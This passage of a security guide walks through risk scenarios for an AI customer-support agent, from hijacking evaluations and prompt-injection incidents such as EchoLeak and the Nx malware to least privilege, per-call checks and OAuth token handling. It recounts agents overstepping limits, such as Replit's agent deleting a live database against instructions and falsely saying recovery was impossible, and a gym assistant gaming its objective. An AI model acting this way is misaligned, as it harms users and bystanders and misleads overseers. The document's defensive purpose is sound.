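An early government test shows how much the number of attempts and the choice of task can affect an attack's success. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, attacked an agent running a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, reports that the average success rate across five harmful tasks rose from 57% on one attempt to 80% after 25. If the attempts had been independent and every task equally easy, the rate after 25 attempts would have been almost 100%, so attacks on some tasks evidently kept failing despite repeated attempts.

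Adapting attacks to the model had a much larger effect. The best existing attack worked 11% of the time, while the best of the new attacks that CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute designed for that model worked 81% of the time. The model and these rates are long out of date, but in a current assessment, a low success rate for known attacks may likewise last only until someone develops new ones.

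Attackers can do that work out of the company's sight. If they can buy access to the same model, they can build a copy of the support agent and practise on it, so the 12 emails that arrive may be the best of several hundred. They can also reuse each other's attacks. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models, and every model failed at least once. Attacks that beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but the reverse was not true, so a company with a weaker model also has to worry about attacks designed for stronger ones.

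No formula can predict how well attackers will adapt, so a company can calculate the yearly chance twice, once with the measured rate and once with a rate ten times higher. For a measured rate of 1%, the yearly chances are 11% and 72%. If the company would make the same decision in both cases, it doesn't need a better estimate.

### What the company's own tests can show

The company can also send planted emails to a test copy of its own agent. This avoids the question of whether someone else's agent is similar enough, but it takes many clean tests to show that the risk is low. If *n* independent tests produce no successful attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the 95% confidence level. After 300 clean tests, *p* could therefore be 1%, and the yearly chance of a leak could be 11%. To show that the yearly chance is below 1%, the company would need about 3,600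 clean tests. The tests also need to vary, because sending the same email 300 times shows little about how the agent would handle a different one.

The same arithmetic applies to scenario B, where the company guesses that the agent makes one wrong refund per 1,000 emails. If the guess is right, a check of 300 handled emails has a 74% chance of finding no wrong refunds. A check of 3,000 would find three on average, which is enough to tell whether the guess is roughly right. Much of this checking could be automated, for example by searching for orders with two equal refunds.

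Published error rates can't replace this check. OpenAI tested Astra in copies of workplace software, such as email and sales tools. Each task had a safe solution, but unclear instructions and similar-looking items made mistakes easy. With the standard instructions about when to ask the user first, Astra made unauthorised transactions in 4.3% of cases, compared with 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI made the tasks difficult on purpose, and most customer emails are easy, so it would be a misuse of the 4.3% figure to apply it to 24,000 emails and predict over 1,000 wrong refunds a year.

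The comparison between models is more useful because both faced the same tasks. Astra took no destructive actions in this test, which is encouraging for scenario D, but according to the card, a model with no failures in its tests may still be unreliable elsewhere.

### Attacks, demonstrated flaws and unprovoked errors

Incidents show what has gone wrong outside the laboratory. A list that mixes crimes, weaknesses found by researchers and mistakes by agents is easy to misread, because each kind is evidence for a different scenario.

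In August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of packages from Nx, a popular tool for building software. Once installed, the malware collected access tokens and other secrets, and prompted AI coding tools already on the computer, such as Claude Code and Gemini CLI, to search for files worth stealing. The case is good evidence that attackers will use a company's AI tools against it. But it is little help in estimating how often a planted email would work, because the malware was already running on the computer and could prompt the AI tools directly.

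EchoLeak was a demonstrated flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's email and documents. Cross notes that the flaw allowed planted instructions to extract data with no action by the user. Security researchers reported it, and Microsoft fixed it in 2025 and said that no customers had been affected. EchoLeak therefore shows that scenario A was possible in a widely used product from a company with a large security team, but not that criminals were exploiting the flaw.

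In July 2025 Replit's coding agent made an unprovoked error, deleting a live database even though its user, the software investor Jason Lemkin, had told it to make no changes. Lemkin, who described the episode publicly, later recovered the data, which the agent had said was impossible. This incident is the closest of these to scenario D. It also shows that a company shouldn't rely on an agent's own account of whether damage can be undone.

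Another unprovoked error involved an AI assistant that someone had asked to book classes at an Australian gym. The assistant made unapproved changes in the booking system to reserve the classes earlier than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the removal. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) described the case in August, a day after ABC News reported it. ASD connects the case to specification gaming, in which an agent achieves its stated objective in a way that conflicts with what the user wanted.

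The person who lost a place on the waiting list had nothing to do with the assistant. The support agent could do similar harm if it tried to resolve one customer's complaint by editing another customer's record. Neither B nor D quite covers this, because the edit would be deliberate and might affect only one record, so the company should consider adding a variant.

### Why incident lists cannot give a rate

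To estimate likelihood from incidents, an assessor has to divide the number of incidents by the number of chances for something to go wrong, which incident collections don't include. Suppose a collection contains 20 leaks in a year from agents that handle customer email. The yearly rate was 2% if companies ran 1,000 such agents, but 0.02% if they ran 100,000. Nobody publishes a reliable count of these agents, let alone of the emails they read or the planted instructions they ignored.

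The number of incidents is also uncertain. A company may not notice a leak, or may notice it and not disclose it, while striking failures tend to be included in incident collections. The gym case became public because a news organisation reported it. A thousand duplicate refunds of $40 would probably never be known outside the accounts department. Incident counts can also rise because more companies use agents, even if each agent becomes safer.

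Security vendors often supply the missing numbers, but a company should check them before using them. Vendors see attacks that others do not, but they also sell protection against them. Their counts may include blocked attempts, harmless tests or the same event several times. NeuralTrust's figures for GPT-5.6 are fairly easy to check, because an assessor can look for them in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). Cross's article repeats an IBM figure of $5.89 million for the average cost of a breach caused by prompt injection. The company should use that figure only if it can find out how many breaches IBM counted, how large the victims were and how anyone established that prompt injection was the cause.

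Assessors can still use an incident to correct a score that is too low. After EchoLeak, they can no longer justify a likelihood of 1 for scenario A by saying that it needs a very improbable combination of events. They can also base tests on incidents. The support company could recreate the conditions of the Replit deletion by telling a test copy of its agent to make no changes and then giving it a task that seems to require one.

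### The support agent's scores after the evidence

Scenario A's likelihood stays at 4 because most agents in the customer-relationship test failed often and attackers can adapt. If the company runs a model as robust as Astra and has tested its own agent, it could reasonably argue for a 3, provided it records the model's name and the test date beside the score.

B stays at 5, though a count of past mistakes should soon replace the company's guess. D stays at 3. The Replit case shows D can happen, but Astra's results suggest newer models may be less prone to it.

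These tests provide no evidence about C, which bypasses the model. The Salesloft Drift token theft shows that criminals steal such tokens, but the score of 2 depends mainly on how well the company protects its own.

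## Choosing controls and limiting permissions

The scores show which of the support agent's scenarios need attention first. To decide what to do about them, the company goes back through the events in each scenario and asks whether it could block, notice or undo each one.

### From a scenario to its controls

For scenario A, the sequence is:

1. **The planted email arrives.** A filter can block some of these emails, but an attacker can reword the rest.
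2. **The model follows the instructions.** A more robust model does this less often, though none resists every attack.
3. **The agent opens other customers' records.** The customer database can refuse the request, and a log can show that one email led to dozens of lookups.
4. **The agent copies the records into a reply.** Software or a person can check the reply before it goes out.
5. **The reply leaves the company.** Nobody can undo this.

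Controls at the first two steps have to recognise an attack, so a new kind of attack may get past them. Step 3 is the best step to block because the database only has to compare two customer numbers and no data has left the company yet. D is different because the company can undo the damage if it keeps earlier versions of its records, so a good backup may be more useful than another preventive control.

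In GovTech's ARC framework, each control is meant to reduce either the impact of a risk or its likelihood. A backup, for example, makes D less damaging but no less likely. If the company records which effect it expects from each control, the scenarios will be easier to rescore later.

The main candidates for the support agent are:

| Scenario | Permissions | Credentials | Approval | Logging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
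| A: planted instructions leak records | Open only the verified sender's record | Tie access to one customer at a time | A person checks unusual replies | Alert when one email leads to several lookups |
| B: wrong or duplicate refund | Refund only that customer's orders, and never more than the original charge | Little effect | A person approves larger refunds | Alert on equal refunds for one order |
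| C: stolen token | Limit what the token can do | Make tokens short-lived and hard to steal | Little effect if the thief bypasses the agent | Alert on calls from unfamiliar places |
| D: mistaken clean-up | Forbid deletion and limit the number of edits | Little effect | A person approves bulk changes | Alert on a burst of edits, and keep earlier versions |

Permissions are the only type of control that helps substantially in every row, so they are a sensible place to start. For C, however, the billing system itself has to enforce them, because a limit in the agent's own software won't stop a thief who calls the billing system directly.

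### ARC's three control levels

Khoo and colleagues sort ARC's controls into three levels according to how much freedom a team has to change or skip them. A team must adopt cardinal controls (Level 0) as they stand. It should adopt standard controls (Level 1) or adapt them meaningfully to its own system. Best-practice controls (Level 2) are recommendations for high-risk systems.

The levels stop a team from skipping a basic safeguard because it has several minor ones. They don't show whether a control works against a particular scenario. The framework's suggested controls for prompt injection through malicious websites are a filter that detects attacks, another that cleans web content before it enters the prompt, and a search service that returns structured results instead of raw pages. A company could adopt all three and still give its agent access to every customer's record.

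Some controls also appear under several risks. If the support company lists its email filter under four risks, a single new attack that defeats the filter could remove its protection against all four.

### Enforced limits and instructions in the prompt

The support company could write "never open another customer's record" in the agent's standing instructions, or it could set the customer database to reject requests for other customers' records. IMDA prefers the second kind of limit, especially for riskier actions. A planted email can make the agent disregard an instruction, but the database will reject the request regardless of what the model has read.

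IMDA adds that prompt instructions tend to vary between users, while a company can define an enforced limit once for everyone. A company can likewise enforce procedures through the workflow instead of relying on prompts. For example, if a refund must follow a lookup, the workflow can keep the refund tool unavailable until the lookup has happened.

Enforced limits need a rule that software can check, and no such rule exists for some risks. For example, nobody can list every rude or misleading sentence, so a second model that reviews replies may work better. IMDA recommends more monitoring or human review where a limit is less reliable.

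The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners use an example to show the danger of relying on an agent's judgement. An update agent has broad write access to company devices, and a malicious insider asks it to apply a security patch and also "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its permissions allow both. An instruction to be careful might have helped, but limiting write access to the files the patch needed to change would have prevented the agent from deleting the logs. The agencies also want constraints that agents cannot override and advise against letting agents change their own privileges.

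### NIST's control overlays for agents

A company might prefer a recognised list of controls to one it assembled itself. NIST already has a general catalogue of security and privacy controls, SP 800-53, and is preparing versions of it for AI, called control overlays. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes these overlays, which select controls from the catalogue, modify them for a particular technology, add guidance and set values that the catalogue leaves open. NIST has proposed one use case for single agents and another for several agents working together.

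Neither is available yet. NIST's January 2026 plan lists the agent overlay as the last of five volumes and schedules the final series for 2027, if resources allow. NIST intended to publish drafts of the first two volumes by its third fiscal quarter, which ended in June. But the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026), still offered only the January outline when NIST updated it on 20 October. The update also announced that COSAiS (Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems) had been renamed COSIS, because an executive order now requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence".

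In the meantime, a company can use the catalogue directly. Its entry on least privilege, AC-6, applies to agents as well as people. The sample entry in the January outline was written for predictive AI, which makes forecasts and classifications, but it also calls for minimum access rights for "users, services, models, and pipelines". The outline assumes that an organisation already has NIST's moderate set of controls, but many small companies don't have it.

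NIST has moved faster on describing attacks. On 9 November it released a draft of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and colleagues, 2026), a taxonomy of attacks and mitigations. The draft is open for comment until 18 December. According to NIST's announcement, this edition focuses on agents and has a new index of attacks on them. An assessor can use the draft to look for scenarios missing from an assessment, but it doesn't replace an overlay.

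### Least privilege for the support agent

Least privilege means giving a person or program only the access their task requires. For an agent, the company has to decide separately what the agent may read, what it may change, which records it may access, and how much it may do in a given time.

**Reading and writing.** The support agent needs to record what it did, but "edit record" lets it change any field. The company could replace this tool with "add note", which can't alter existing text, and "change delivery address", which changes one field. A mistaken clean-up could then add thousands of useless notes or wrong addresses, but it couldn't erase order histories. IMDA advises against any write access to tables in sensitive databases unless the task strictly requires it.

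Read access deserves the same attention. The agent probably doesn't need customers' dates of birth or full payment details to answer questions about orders, and an attacker can't extract data from it that it never receives. Stability Solutions, a company that builds data-verification systems, gave its first public-facing agent a separate, specially selected dataset, according to IMDA's case study. Its internal agents have much wider access.

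The $200 per-refund limit doesn't prevent split or repeated refunds. A better rule is to cap total refunds on each order at what the customer paid. The company can also cap total daily refunds. It receives about 66 emails a day, so a $200 refund for each would cost about $13,000. If normal refunds come to $800 a day, a $1,500 cap leaves room for busy days and limits the loss before someone looks into it the next morning.

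Limiting how many records an agent can edit per hour slows the damage from a mistake. Suppose the agent rarely edits more than 15 records an hour and the limit is 30. A mistaken clean-up of 10,000 records would then take about two weeks instead of a few minutes, which gives staff time to stop it if the system alerts them.

Terminal 3, a data privacy company, combines several of these limits in its payroll agent. As IMDA describes it, the human resources director issues a new authorisation before each monthly run, listing the employee records the agent may use, the contribution rates, the limits on expense claims and the maximum total bank transfer. Secure hardware checks each action against the authorisation and blocks anything outside it. Salaries and account details stay inside that hardware, and the agent receives only reference codes.

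This design protects well against leaks, since the agent has no personal data in its input to reveal. It protects less well against mistakes. A ceiling on the total transfer wouldn't stop the agent from overpaying one employee and underpaying another by the same amount, so the company still has to check individual payments.

### Ambient authority

Agents often have more access than anyone decided to give them. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) attributes much of this to ambient authority, the rights a program picks up from the environment it runs in. For example, a developer may store a cloud password on a server for one program. An agent on the same server can then use the password too, even though its task doesn't need it.

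Goel, who works at Microsoft, distinguishes ambient authority from a mismatch between an agent's tools and its purpose. A tool that can run any command is too powerful for an agent that summarises documents. If that tool can also use a password left on the server, the agent has ambient authority as well. Fixing one problem doesn't necessarily fix the other, because a more limited tool may still be able to use a password that grants broad access.

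Agents that serve many employees have a similar problem. In one of Goel's scenarios, an agent helps developers across a company and runs with company-wide credentials. An employee without access to a code repository asks the agent for the code, and the agent fetches it without any software malfunctioning. The agent is a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler.

Goel tested four problems of this kind with an agent running GPT-5.1, ten times each without a control and ten times with one:

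| What the agent did | Control | Unsafe runs before | Unsafe runs after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran commands when reading and writing files was enough | A shorter list of permitted tools | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Followed instructions planted in a file | A filter for malicious content | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Read secrets stored in its environment | Removing the secrets | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Ran a script that sent secrets out | Checking scripts against a policy | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

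The content filter did worst and added the most running time, about 54 minutes, because the agent kept retrying around the filtered text. Removing the secrets added 23 seconds. This supports the case for limiting access before trying to recognise attacks, but ten runs are very few. Even if none of the ten were unsafe, the true rate of unsafe runs could be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. Goel presents the experiment as an illustration and doesn't claim that the rates apply elsewhere.

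### Limiting scenario A to one customer

To prevent scenario A, the company should set the customer database to give the agent access only to the sender's record while it handles an email. An attacker who asks for everyone's data can then get only their own. The model may still try to follow the planted instructions, but the database blocks the calls that would carry them out. Allowing replies only to the sender doesn't prevent this attack, because the sender is the attacker.

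IMDA's rule of thumb for agents working on someone's behalf is that a person shouldn't be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. A customer has a right only to their own record, so the support agent should have that customer's rights only while it handles one email from them.

Security now depends on knowing who the sender is, since an attacker can forge a customer's address. Email authentication standards such as DMARC help the company detect forged addresses, but they check the sending domain, not the person who wrote the message. For sensitive requests, the company could ask the customer to log in. It should also send replies only to the address already in the customer's record.

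The model must not choose the customer number either, because an attacker could plant an email telling it to use a different one. The software around the model should work out the number from the verified sender and attach it to every call, and the database should reject any call for another customer.

Under these conditions, an attacker who takes over a customer's mailbox can still get that customer's record. This is a serious loss for one person, but far smaller than a leak of the whole database. The conditions also limit the harm from the planted notes that taint tracing revealed, because text saved on the attacker's own record no longer enters the agent's input when the agent works for someone else.

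This control doesn't stop an attacker who wants money. Someone with a real account and a real order can still try to talk the agent into a refund they aren't owed. The data-flow rules of Doshi and colleagues, which track where private data may go, wouldn't prevent this either, so the company still needs the refund limits.

### Checking permissions at every call

The one-customer limit changes with each email, so a check when the agent starts up isn't enough. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that an attacker can exploit a "stale" decision, meaning access that a system granted earlier and never reconsidered. In their support-ticket scenario, the agent kept using saved permissions after an attacker had compromised one of its components.

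The agencies recommend a central service that decides on each action as it comes up. For the support agent, the service would need data on which email the agent is handling, which customer sent it and how much the agent has refunded that day, none of which is available at start-up.

Many existing systems can't make such fine distinctions. IMDA notes that authorisation systems typically use fixed scopes defined in advance. A scope might allow an agent to "read customer records", but it can't express "read record 1234 until this email is closed". The company may have to add its own checking software in front of the database, or use short-lived credentials that each name one customer.

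Frequent checks also don't help if the rules behind them are wrong. If the company stops selling a product but leaves its old refund policy in place, all 96,000 checks a year against that policy will give the wrong answer. The checking service can also break down. The company should then have the agent stop and pass the work to staff, because running without checks is most dangerous when something else has already gone wrong.

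### A six-stage check for tool calls

Pan and Hou (2026), in *Agent-First Tool APIs*, describe a working version of per-call checks in a commercial system for managing maintenance jobs and other tasks across chains of stores. Every tool call passes through six stages. A $40 refund by the support agent would go through them like this:

1. **Schema validation.** The software checks that the call has an order number and that the amount is a number. If not, it returns an error that helps the agent correct the call.
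2. **Capability permission.** It checks whether this agent may use the refund tool at all.
3. **Object scope.** It checks whether this order belongs to the customer the agent is working for.
4. **Risk assessment.** It works out how risky this particular refund is.
5. **Approval gate.** If the risk is too high, the refund waits for a person.
6. **Execution.** The billing system pays the refund.

Stages 2 and 3 separate the question of which actions a person or agent may take from the question of which records or customers those actions may apply to. Companies often combine the two. For example, a store manager may be allowed to search maintenance tickets, but only those for their own store. Similarly, the support agent may issue refunds, but only to the customer who wrote in.

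At stage 4, each tool starts with a risk level of low (0), medium (1), high (2) or critical (3). The software adds a level if the call affects more than ten items, belongs to a batch of more than five, can't be undone, overwrites published content or crosses from one brand to another. It subtracts a level if the call affects one item or stays within the user's own store. A call that ends up at 2 or above needs approval.

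Suppose the support company rates "edit record" as medium. A call that edits one record drops to 0 and goes ahead. A call that edits 5,000 records gains two levels, reaches 3 and waits for a person. This would stop scenario D if the clean-up came as one large call, but the support agent's tool edits one record at a time, so the software would rate each of the 5,000 calls low. The company therefore needs to count edits over time as well as within each call.

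The system also guards against duplicate actions by building a key from selected inputs. If the same key appears again within 24 hours, the system returns the first result without acting again. This would prevent the duplicate refund in scenario B when a timeout makes the agent retry. It wouldn't help if the customer wrote again three days later and the agent hadn't recorded the first refund. Comparing total refunds with the original charge would catch both cases.

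Of the system's 85 tools, 20 require approval. Over four weeks, agents made 1,247 calls that changed something, and the risk assessment unnecessarily raised the risk level of 23 of them, which Pan and Hou report as a false-alarm rate of 1.84%. If the average escalation rate they report, 18.3%, applies to the same calls, about 228 were escalated, one in ten of them unnecessarily. Nobody counted the risky calls that went through without escalation, though an assessor would want that figure most.

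Pan and Hou also compared their design with a conventional interface on 50 tasks, using the same model. The agent completed 44 tasks with the new design and 32 with the conventional one. Errors from invented or incorrect identifiers fell from 14 to 2, which is encouraging for scenario B, where a wrong customer number can send money to the wrong person. But the new design also let the agent search by description and preview its actions, so the improvement can't be attributed to the six checks alone. The comparison didn't measure resistance to attacks, and all the evidence comes from one company's system.

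### Whether permissions limit the possible harm

The argument for starting with permissions is that if an agent can do only what its permissions allow, those permissions limit how much harm it can do, however badly the model behaves. The company then doesn't have to predict the model's mistakes or an attacker's methods. This is a good argument, but each of its three premises can fail.

A company may not know everything an agent is permitted to do. A credential may allow more than the agent's tools suggest, and ambient authority, which comes from the environment the agent runs in, adds rights that no one listed. Goel describes an agent in a restricted environment that can start an automated process for releasing software. That process has permission to change live systems, so the agent can change them indirectly. An assessor who looked only at the agent's own account would greatly underestimate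 what the agent can do.

The second premise is that something enforces the permissions. A rule in the prompt doesn't enforce them, and neither does a saved decision that nobody has checked since start-up. Even a genuine check can contain a bug, so the company should test the permissions by making forbidden calls directly, without the model, and confirming that the database rejects them. This is much easier than testing the model, because the same forbidden call should fail every time.

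The third is that permitted actions remain harmless when combined. Reading a record and sending a reply are both ordinary parts of the support agent's job, but together they make up scenario A, much like the tool chains that Zha and colleagues found. A company that approves permissions one by one can end up with a dangerous set without making an obviously bad decision.

Even when all three premises hold, the limit may be too high to be reassuring. The support agent's original permissions capped its refunds at $4.8 million a year. Also, a permission that allows a correct refund will allow a mistaken one of the same size to the same customer. Permissions are best at preventing the largest losses, so the company will need other controls for small, frequent errors.

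### The cost of narrow permissions

Every limit will sometimes block legitimate work. Suppose 8% of the support company's emails come from addresses it doesn't have on file, perhaps because customers write from work or on behalf of a parent. The agent could no longer open those customers' records, so staff would have to handle 1,920 emails a year, which would take 160 hours at five minutes each. The company would probably accept this to protect its whole customer database, but it should count those hours when deciding whether the agent is worthwhile.

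In Goel's experiment, the shorter list of tools reduced the number of completed tasks from seven to six out of ten. A difference of one task could easily be chance, though some loss of usefulness would be expected. Pan and Hou's design took 4.6 seconds per task, compared with 3.1 for the conventional interface, and used 37% more tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for. Elsewhere the paper reports a net saving of 680 tokens per task, but its own comparison shows an increase of exactly 680, so a company should plan for a higher bill.

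Permissions also need upkeep. One of Pan and Hou's false alarms occurred because someone had created a new role without giving it a permission it needed. Giving an agent too much access is more dangerous and harder to notice, since nobody complains about it. The support company should assign someone to review the agent's permissions on a set date and whenever its tasks change.

Narrow permissions can also fail when staff get tired of dealing with hundreds of blocked requests and someone suggests temporarily giving the agent full access. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend starting with little access and widening it in stages. The support company could let the agent read records and draft replies for a month, then allow small refunds, and use the log of blocked calls to decide which limits to relax.

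## Credentials and agent identity

Permissions determine which records the support agent may open and how much it may refund. The agent uses credentials to prove to each system that those permissions apply to it. Authentication is checking who a caller is, and authorisation is deciding what the caller may do. In scenario C, a thief is making calls with the agent's token, so the billing system can apply the right rules and still pay out.

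### Three ways to give an agent access

Suppose Marta manages a company's support team. The company could let the agent log in as Marta. It could give the agent a service account, which belongs to software instead of a person, and share that account with other programs. Or it could register the agent under its own name and have Marta authorise it to act for her.

| Arrangement | What a thief gains | What the record shows | How the company withdraws access |
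|---|---|---|---|
| Marta's login | Everything Marta can open, including systems the agent never uses | Marta did it | Change her password and end her sessions, which also interrupts her work |
| Shared service account | Everything that any of the programs needs | The account did it, but not which program | Replace the secret in every program at once |
| The agent's own identity, acting for Marta | Only what this agent may do for her | The agent did it on Marta's authority | Disable the agent, or cancel Marta's authorisation |

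Agents often borrow employees' logins because this is quick to set up, according to *Back to the Future*, NIST's August 2026 post on agent identity. An agent that uses the login of an employee named Marta can't do more than she could. But Marta can probably open staff files as well as customer emails, so the agent probably can too. If she leaves, someone may keep her account active to keep the agent running. An agent that runs on an employee's computer under the employee's account has the same problems.

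A shared account makes it hard to withdraw an agent's access. If the agent, a nightly sales report and the web shop all use one key, replacing it may stop the shop from taking orders, so staff have a reason to wait until they are sure the key was stolen. In *Who Governs the Machine?*, Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) cite an Entro Labs finding that 45.6% of teams rely on shared keys when agents authenticate to each other.

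NIST wants organisations to treat agents as "first-class entities" with their own identifiers, credentials and rights, tied to the person or system that operates them. Enterprise Security Tech reports that the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend a distinct identity for each agent. Separate identities take more work, and some older systems can't support them. If a billing system issues only one key for the whole company, for example, the connector can hold that key and accept calls only from the agent's own identity. The billing system will still record only the shared key, so the connector has to keep its own record of the agent's calls.

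### An OAuth authorisation, step by step

OAuth is a standard that lets a person give a program limited access to an account without handing over a password. MCP uses it as the main way to authorise agents, as Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, note. For the support agent's mailbox it would go like this:

1. The company registers the agent with the mail provider's authorisation server, the service that issues tokens. The agent gets an identifier and a secret of its own.
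2. The agent's software sends Marta's browser to that server with a list of scopes, the types of access it wants. Here they are "read mail" and "send mail".
3. Marta logs in on the server's own page and approves the scopes. The agent never sees her password.
4. The server sends her browser back to the agent's software with a code that works once and expires within minutes.
5. The software sends the code and the agent's secret straight to the server, which returns an access token and usually a refresh token.
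6. The connector attaches the access token to each call. The mail system checks that the token is genuine, current, meant for this system and sufficient for the action.
7. When the access token expires, the software uses the refresh token to get a new one. Marta doesn't have to be there.

Marta has now delegated some of her access to the agent. A good delegated token names both Marta and the agent. If the mail system records only Marta's name, the company can't tell from the record which of them acted, even after completing all seven steps. A borrowed login leaves the same problem.

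Developers often request broad scopes to get an agent working, and nobody narrows them afterwards. Kurtz and Krawiecka call this token scope inflation. Ordinary scopes are also coarse. NIST points to an extension called Rich Authorization Requests, which would let an agent request permission to refund up to $40 on one order instead of permission to "issue refunds".

Delegation gets harder when agents pass work to each other. If the support agent handed its mailbox token to a refund agent, the refund agent could read the mail too. The refund agent should instead get a new token with narrower access. The draft standard Transaction Tokens is meant to carry the details of an authorisation along such a chain, so that each agent gets no more access than the one before it.

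The support agent also works at night, when no employee is asking it to do anything. OAuth lets a program authenticate as itself and get a token for its own rights. This suits an unattended agent, but the token doesn't identify a person responsible for the agent, so the company has to record an owner elsewhere. The agent must also prove its identity to get its first token. The SPIFFE framework can replace a stored password for this step. The platform checks which program is running and issues it a cryptographic identity.

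### The Salesloft Drift theft

Drift is an AI chat agent from Salesloft, a sales software company. Companies connected it to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records. In August 2025, someone stole the OAuth tokens that Drift held for those connections.

Larsen, Lin and colleagues at Google and its security firm Mandiant (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the thief used the tokens to export large volumes of data from many companies' Salesforce systems. The thefts began by 8 August and continued until at least 18 August. The published queries first count accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases, then retrieve details of users and up to 10,000 support cases at a time. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

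The investigators think the thief mainly wanted more credentials. After exporting the data, the thief searched it for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. People paste credentials into support requests, so a thief who steals a company's support records may also get into systems that the company's agent never touched.

On 20 August, 12 days after the first known use of the stolen tokens, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens. Salesloft had indicated that customers who didn't connect Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. But on 28 August the investigators confirmed that the thief had also taken tokens for Drift's email connection and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. They then told customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised. A company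 whose supplier has had tokens stolen should cut off all of that supplier's connections at once, without waiting for the supplier to work out which ones the thief used.

In the email part of the theft, the thief could reach only accounts that someone had specifically connected to Drift, not other accounts at the same company.

The case closely matches scenario C. The thief didn't have to trick Drift's model, and Larsen and colleagues found no flaw in Salesforce's core platform. The case also shows that the support company's likelihood score of 2 depends on the company storing its own tokens. If an outside supplier ran the agent, the tokens would be stored with those of hundreds of other customers, which would make a much more attractive target, and a score of 3 would be easier to defend. The impact score stays at 5 in either case, and the thief's search for passwords further supports it.

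### Ninety days or one hour

Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them, so a shorter lifetime limits how long a thief can use a stolen one. A thief who steals a token at a random point in its life has an average of 45 days left to use it if it was issued for 90 days, and 30 minutes if it was issued for one hour.

*Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025) recommends that access tokens last no more than an hour. This draft was written for US federal agencies and their cloud providers, but its advice also suits other organisations. NIST and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published the final version in September 2026 (NIST, 2026).

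Short token lifetimes protect much better when combined with a limit on volume, because an hour can be long enough to copy a whole database. In the Drift case, the attackers requested up to 10,000 records per query. If the support company limited the agent to 100 records an hour, a one-hour token would yield about 100 records and a 90-day token up to 216,000.

A stolen refresh token can undo the difference altogether. The thief uses it to get a new access token every hour, just as the agent does:

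| What the thief steals | Longest use if nobody notices |
|---|---|
| A 90-day access token | 90 days |
| A one-hour access token | 1 hour |
| A one-hour access token and a 90-day refresh token | 90 days, and up to an hour more |

The thief may also need the agent's own secret from step 1 to use the refresh token, but software often stores the two together. The Hacker News reports that the Drift thief took refresh tokens too. A single one-hour access token couldn't have lasted through ten days of exports.

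One defence is to replace the refresh token each time someone uses it. Suppose a thief copies the support agent's refresh token at 10:00 and uses it at 10:05. The server issues a new token to the thief and marks the old one as used. At 10:40 the agent presents the old token. This reuse shows that two parties hold the same token, so the server cancels both tokens and the company has to authorise the agent again. This works only if the real agent is still running. If the company has switched it off, nobody presents the old token, and the thief may be able to renew access indefinitely.

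Proof of possession is stronger. The agent signs each request with a private key, so a copied token is useless without the key. NIST recommends a version called Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), which can prevent many token thefts from causing harm. DPoP doesn't help if the thief controls the machine that holds the key. Galluzzo and Regenscheid want agencies to add such protections, along with ways to detect a compromise, when software such as the support agent uses refresh tokens without a person present.

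### Revocation and rotation

Revoking an access token often doesn't take effect immediately, because many systems check the token's signature and expiry time without contacting the server that issued it. Galluzzo and Regenscheid therefore favour short-lived access tokens combined with refresh tokens. If the support company discovers a theft at 14:10 and cancels the refresh token, an access token issued at 14:00 may work until 15:00, but the thief can't get another. If the access token lasted 90 days and was checked the same way, the company might have no quick remedy except replacing the key that signs everyone's tokens.

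The company should practise cancelling the three connectors' tokens before it needs to. Someone on duty at a weekend has to know where to cancel each token, and whether cancelling it also stops the access tokens already in use.

Rotation means replacing a secret on a schedule, whether or not anyone suspects a theft. It matters most for secrets that don't expire, such as the agent's OAuth secret or a legacy billing key. If the company replaces a key every 30 days, a thief can use a stolen one for 15 days on average. Rotation won't stop a thief who can read the new key where the company stores it.

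Unused connectors need deleting too. If the company uninstalls a marketing connector after a trial, the connector's refresh token may still work for anyone who has a copy. The company also has to cancel the authorisation in the customer database. Kurtz and Krawiecka rate such orphaned identities as a critical risk because the access stays open and nobody watches it. A quarterly check of the company's inventory, with a date of last use for each connector, would find most of them. If nobody is sure whether a connector is still needed, the company can disable it for two weeks before deleting it.

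### Keeping credentials away from the model

The software around the model can attach the token to each call, so the token never needs to be in the model's input. If it is, an attacker can plant an email that tells the agent to include the token in a reply, and scenario A then leads to scenario C.

Tokens can get into the input when a developer pastes a key into the standing instructions to make a test work, or when the agent reads a settings file that contains one. NIST reports that people often leave keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files, text documents and logs. MCP also has an elicitation feature, which lets the agent ask a person for more information during a task. Under the protocol, it should not be used for sensitive information, because an employee might type in a password.

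The usual solution is a secrets vault, a separate service that stores credentials and releases them only to approved programs. The support company should let the connectors fetch tokens from the vault and block the agent's other tools from reaching it. It should also search past emails and customer notes for passwords, since the agent can read those without using the vault.

### Access that builds up across systems

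Kurtz and Krawiecka classify 37 risks involving AI and identity into eight groups. One risk is cross-system privilege accumulation, in which separately authorised grants add up to access that no one explicitly approved. Another is multi-system data aggregation, in which an agent combines data from several systems into a collection that no one anticipated when making the individual grants.

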